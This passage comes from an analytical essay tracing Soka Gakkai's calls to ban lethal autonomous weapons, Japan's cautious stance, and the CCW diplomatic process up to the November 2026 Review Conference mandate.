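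Japan's own position was more cautious. Its ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, told the Geneva meeting on 25 March that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. But he mentioned the "positive effects" of autonomous systems under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage, as reported in the Associated Press article *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019).

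Four days later a reporter from the Asahi Shimbun asked Kono about the paper Japan had submitted to the talks. The reporter said Japan had acknowledged for the first time that a binding document would be difficult, and wanted to limit regulation to fully autonomous weapons. Kono denied that Japan was "completely turning its back on regulations". He said that nobody should develop lethal weapons that needed no human participation, but that countries still disagreed on definitions and it would be "quite difficult to suddenly implement regulations". He also warned against hampering AI, which he said could reduce human error and save manpower. The source for this exchange is the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Press Conference by Foreign Minister Taro Kono* (2019).

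Akahata's *Japan should move toward international ban on AI weapons* (2019), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, quoted a blunter remark from March, in which Kono reportedly said that AI-equipped arms "could be effective and efficient" for a country with a declining population. The phrase is not in the ministry's English transcript of 29 March, though the point about manpower is. He may have said it on another occasion, or the difference may come from translation. The editorial also criticised the government for not supporting a ban. On this issue the Communists, old rivals of Komeito, were closer to Ikeda's position than Komeito was.

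Akimoto gives three reasons for the government's reluctance. Officials feared that a treaty would restrict civilian robotics and make Japan less competitive. The armed forces were short of people, and the defence guidelines of December 2018 included plans to invest in AI. Japan also depended on the United States for its security. Akimoto bases the first two reasons on statements by ministers and officials, but infers the third largely from international relations theory and reports of joint drone development, without direct evidence of American pressure.

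### Whether the proposal influenced Japan

Ikeda's proposal compared LAWS to nuclear weapons, but the comparison was already common. Musk and other technology executives had used it in an open letter in 2017, and Toyama had repeated it in parliament in March 2018. On 28 January 2019, two days after Ikeda published, Kono told parliament that AI could change war as fundamentally as gunpowder and nuclear weapons had. The timing suggests that Ikeda may have influenced him, but Kono could have taken the comparison from elsewhere.

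Ikeda's proposal is more likely to have influenced Komeito's request, since the party's politicians had every reason to read what he wrote. But Komeito had already been raising the issue for a year, and it did not adopt his central demand. Akimoto, Kyodo News, Associated Press and Akahata all describe Japanese policy in 2019 without crediting Ikeda or Soka Gakkai. He may have encouraged Komeito privately or by example, but there is no evidence that he changed what the government did.

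The government and supporters of a treaty stayed in contact. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, met Kono in September 2019. In December 2020 the Toda Peace Institute, a research body that Ikeda had founded, held an online symposium on LAWS. Takamizawa, by then a former ambassador, gave the main talk, and the Japan director of Human Rights Watch was a discussant. The invitation mentioned a concern the government shared, that controls on military technology might affect civilian uses.

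Japan then worked mainly with its allies. From 2022 it submitted papers to the Geneva talks with a group that included the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, South Korea and Poland, according to Japan's disarmament delegation. Four of those six were on the Campaign's 2019 list of states opposed to new law.

### The interfaith appeals

SGI was not among the thirteen organisations in the Campaign's delegation to the November 2019 meeting. It was more visible in joint appeals with other religious groups. In February 2021, on the first International Day of Human Fraternity, it issued *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity* with the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi Northern California, a Catholic peace group.

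According to Ekklesia (2021), the signatories called for an "urgent and firm rejection" of the development of fully autonomous weapons and asked all UN members to preserve meaningful human control over force. They repeated the claim that the weapons would lower the threshold for war. They also argued that machine learning tends to "replicate existing biases", which disproportionately affects vulnerable people, and that nobody should reduce a human being to a set of numbers.

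Bias is a real weakness of systems that learn from data. A weapon trained on records of past attacks might treat men of a certain age or appearance as threats because soldiers had done so. But bias is a weaker basis for a permanent ban, because engineers could reduce it with better data and testing, and human soldiers are also biased.

The objection to turning people into numbers would apply even if the weapon identified every combatant correctly. It also avoids a difficulty in Ikeda's argument, which relied heavily on what the attacker could feel or regret. Under this objection, the person under attack is wronged whatever the commander feels afterwards. The drawback is that the objection also applies to systems other than LAWS. Software that ranks people as possible targets and leaves the final decision to an officer also turns them into numbers, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would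 not cover it.

The appeal also warned that such weapons could be used in policing and border control. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a new protocol to it would not stop a police force from using an autonomous weapon. People who shared this concern had a reason to want a treaty negotiated elsewhere, or at least additional rules.

### From the 2021 Review Conference to the 2023 mandate

The pandemic disrupted the talks planned for 2020, and the Review Conference of December 2021 did not open treaty negotiations. CCW members gave the expert group another ten days of meetings in 2022. *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations* (Iwamoto, 2023) lists two five-day sessions, in March and July, with three rounds of informal online meetings between them.

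In May 2023 the Inter-Faith Group of Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign's name by then) addressed a statement to the expert group. Soka Gakkai International includes the statement among its joint appeals for new international law on autonomy in weapons.

That November, nearly five years after Ikeda's proposal, CCW members asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, a set of "elements of an instrument" and to report to the next Review Conference in 2026. The mandate left open what kind of instrument it would be. States that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while others could still hold out for a political declaration or no agreement at all.

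The meeting that approved the mandate opened in Geneva on 15 November 2023. Ikeda died in Tokyo the same day, aged 95.

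## Treaty talks and SGI's revised demand, 2024 to November 2026

The expert group had until 2026 to write its elements. From 2024 to 2026, more than half of the CCW's members declared support for negotiations, while SGI narrowed its proposed ban.

### Vienna and Tokyo in 2024

On 29 and 30 April 2024, Austria's foreign ministry held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, outside the CCW. More than 1,000 people from 144 states attended, according to SGI (2024). Hayato Yamashita, an SGI programme coordinator, asked on its behalf for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomy in weapons systems. Ikeda had asked only for prohibition. Adding regulation implies that some of these weapons would stay legal. However, SGI by then referred to autonomous weapons systems (AWS), a wider class that includes weapons not meant to kill.

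At a campaigners' forum the day before, Sanya Rajpal of SGI's UN office joined a panel on "digital dehumanisation". SGI's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, a paper on military AI, defines this as reducing humans to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. The objection is the same as the interfaith one of 2021, but the term is new.

A month later, on 24 May, Japan replied to the UN General Assembly's request for states' views. Japan (2024) repeated that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons "that operate completely without human involvement". It added that nobody should be free to develop or use them if they lack an appropriate level of human judgement and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. This sounds close to Ikeda's demand, but how close depends on what "completely" means, since somebody who launches a swarm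 of drones into an area has been involved in some way. Japan also did not say how much judgement is appropriate.

Japan also disagreed with Ikeda about the form of the rules. It said the outcome needed "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", such as codes of conduct, guidelines and political declarations. It argued that rules are effective only if they are universal, so the states with the most advanced technology have to take part and agree. In the paper, Japan also repeated its earlier arguments about human error, manpower and civilian technology.

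*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), defends this reasoning. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Japan might accept limits that its neighbours did not. ThePrint noted in March 2026 that several European states have left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats, which gives the worry some support. But a non-binding text would not oblige China, Russia or North Korea to do anything either, even if all three agreed to it.

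### Counting the supporters

From 2024 the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts of the elements, known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. *Working paper* (2025), by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, presented the same position to the CCW's annual meeting that November and held that states could settle any outstanding issues during the negotiations.

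In its July 2026 statement, Soka Gakkai International (SGI) said that the 42 states had been ready to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but the joint statement refers only to "an instrument". SGI also said that 70 states supported the joint statement by March 2026, but that figure is a running total of states that had said similar things separately or in groups.

SGI's total was sound, but SGI described it wrongly, as happened with Ikeda's 26 states in 2019. The total comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states at the end of 2025 and another 26 in March 2026, when the African members of the CCW made a group statement. By 4 September the total was 76, but only 47 had signed the joint statement. Some of the 76 had not explicitly backed a binding treaty, while 130 states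 had done so in general terms at some point.

Seventy of the 76 states in the September count were CCW members, a majority of the convention's 128. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the target for a binding instrument. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch admitted in March that states would realistically miss that target but said negotiations could still start.

The General Assembly, which decides by majority, also pressed for negotiations. In 2025 its First Committee approved *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution that asked CCW members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported 156 votes in favour. On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI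 weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. However, the committee cannot give the CCW orders, and any of the five opponents that is a CCW member could block a decision there alone.

### SGI's statement of July 2026

SGI published a statement from its Global Perspectives Committee, which develops ideas from Ikeda's peace proposals, on 23 July, between the expert group's March session and its last one. SGI called for an international framework to regulate AWS, but its main demand was "a comprehensive prohibition" of those designed to pick out and attack people. In 2019 Ikeda had wanted a treaty "comprehensively prohibiting" all LAWS, so SGI's new demand covered a smaller group of weapons.

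SGI did not draw attention to the change. It quoted Ikeda's passage on the ethical disconnect at length but left out his request for a total ban, though it did recall that he had wanted a framework "prohibiting the development and deployment" of robotic weapons. In its press release (SGI, 2026), SGI says only that he "first called for regulation", and does not mention that he wanted these weapons prohibited.

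SGI also changed its argument. It repeated Ikeda's two questions, whether a machine could hold back and whether anyone would feel remorse afterwards, but gave conscience a larger role. It described conscience as a force that has long supported international law, and warned that humans could lose the power to end a war. It wrote more than Ikeda had about the reduction of people to data, and quoted a similar warning from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026. It also worried about software that profiles people by group and treats some of them as inherently criminal.

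SGI took a Buddhist story from the *Dirghagama*, a collection of early sutras. A king abandons the laws that protected his people, and society decays until everyone attacks anyone they meet, as hunters attack deer. A few refuse to join in, saying, "If you do not harm me, I will not harm you." When the survivors meet, they rejoice that the others are alive, and compassion slowly returns. This story supports the case for a treaty better than Weizsäcker's night march, in which two columns spontaneously spared each other, because the people in the sutra promise not to harm others on condition that others do the same. States do roughly this when they sign a disarmament treaty.

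SGI also had a new reply to the claim that precise weapons spare civilians. It asked whether governments would still find autonomous weapons acceptable if another state used them against their own people. This reply is better than Ikeda's comparison with "clean" nuclear weapons because it reminds the states developing the technology that others will get it. But it doesn't settle whether precise weapons spare civilians, and a government under attack might well prefer its enemy to have accurate weapons.

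### What a ban on antipersonnel weapons would leave lawful

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the narrower ban at the expert group's March 2026 session, calling it essential for compliance with humanitarian law. The reasoning is that a tank is normally a lawful target because of what it is, while a person's status can change. A soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian becomes one only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A weapon that selects people therefore has to judge what they are doing and what they intend, and Arkin had listed recognising surrender among the problems he had not solved.

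The ICRC followed on 28 August with a working paper on the critical elements of a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). It wanted a second prohibition, on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, and restrictions on the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for much the same two bans before the Review Conference. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Türk's first ban would cover weapons that target people by design or in practice.

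The words "in practice" matter because SGI's wording covers systems "designed to" engage people. An army could buy a weapon designed to recognise vehicles, send it down a road full of private cars, and truthfully say it was not designed to target people. The prohibition would not cover the weapon, even though the attack might be a war crime.

Many autonomous weapons would remain legal under SGI's ban, subject to whatever restrictions states agreed on. The Phalanx could still shoot down rockets. A loitering munition could still select and attack a radar station, warship or tank, even if this killed the people inside. The ban would presumably cover the drone swarm near Bakhmut, since its targets were combatants. It might not cover the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because that drone was heading for a petrol station. The ban would also exclude software that proposes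 human targets for an officer to approve, though SGI expressed concern about the opacity and speed of such systems in its submission on military AI.

The narrower ban mostly fits Ikeda's reasoning better than the one he proposed, because his concern was one person's recognition of another. But he would probably have minded the gap it leaves. If the Russians Weizsäcker met that night had been riding in lorries, an anti-vehicle weapon could have attacked them without breaching the ban.

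SGI gave no reason for asking for less, beyond its support for the Red Cross and for Stop Killer Robots, which had backed the proposal. One clear advantage is that states could keep the missile defences they already own. It is also easier to build a coalition around a demand that the Red Cross has already made.

### The elements of September 2026

The expert group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September. In March, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegates keep deleting paragraphs until nobody objects. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She also asked for a ban on systems that target people, but was willing to leave it to the negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group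 of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September. The report defines LAWS in much the same terms as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack has decided on the specific target and the time. Ikeda had offered no definition, and this one would have suited his proposal because it covers a weapon sent to find its own victims but not a long-range missile that a crew has aimed at a chosen building.

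The report is weaker on what states must do. According to 日本時事新聞, it tells them to keep LAWS under a responsible human command and to limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. States should also be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's judgement too much. All of these are measures for complying with existing law. The Red Cross complained that the group had not agreed on the content of any new prohibition or restriction, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite wide support.

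Docherty's organisation, Human Rights Watch, concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, members had three main proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the mandate, suggested two years. The United States wanted a non-binding document. The last row of the table shows what the conference adopted.

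| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | End of 2029 for a first version | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued in its working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, that states could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It repeated that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

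The point about revision is fair, but the point about speed is weaker given the American timetable. The blinding laser protocol came into force less than three years after its adoption. At that pace, a protocol agreed in late 2027 would bind its first members in 2030, within a year of the American deadline. This assumes the seven states could have finished on time.

Russia also preferred discussions and voluntary guidelines. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. This is the fullest account of what followed, but Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he describes closed meetings partly from what delegates told him. The final document confirms that the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it doesn't record who objected or why.

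By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, giving Schialer's plan a clear majority. But by Thursday evening, every operative part of his text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording in diplomatic drafts. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".

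On Friday afternoon a compromise emerged under which states would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters of a treaty gradually gave way. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally that presumption was dropped.

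At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

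### The mandate and its reception

The expert group must now write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how to put it into practice. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it. The first session is due to open on 1 March 2027.

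This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which allowed the group to write only the elements of an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called it "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty.

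In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, criticized the delay of two more years. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity, though it took the size of the majority in favor of negotiations as a strong signal. In July, SGI had hoped for a decision to negotiate a treaty banning antipersonnel autonomous weapons systems, but the mandate includes neither the decision nor the ban.

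Some critics have given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold came to the same conclusion.

Negotiations could also start inside the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of members can convene a conference on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in an August briefing. The 70 members that had backed negotiations by September would be enough if all of them were willing to use Article 8 over American and Russian objections. But they had said only that they were ready to negotiate, and the conference itself might require consensus.
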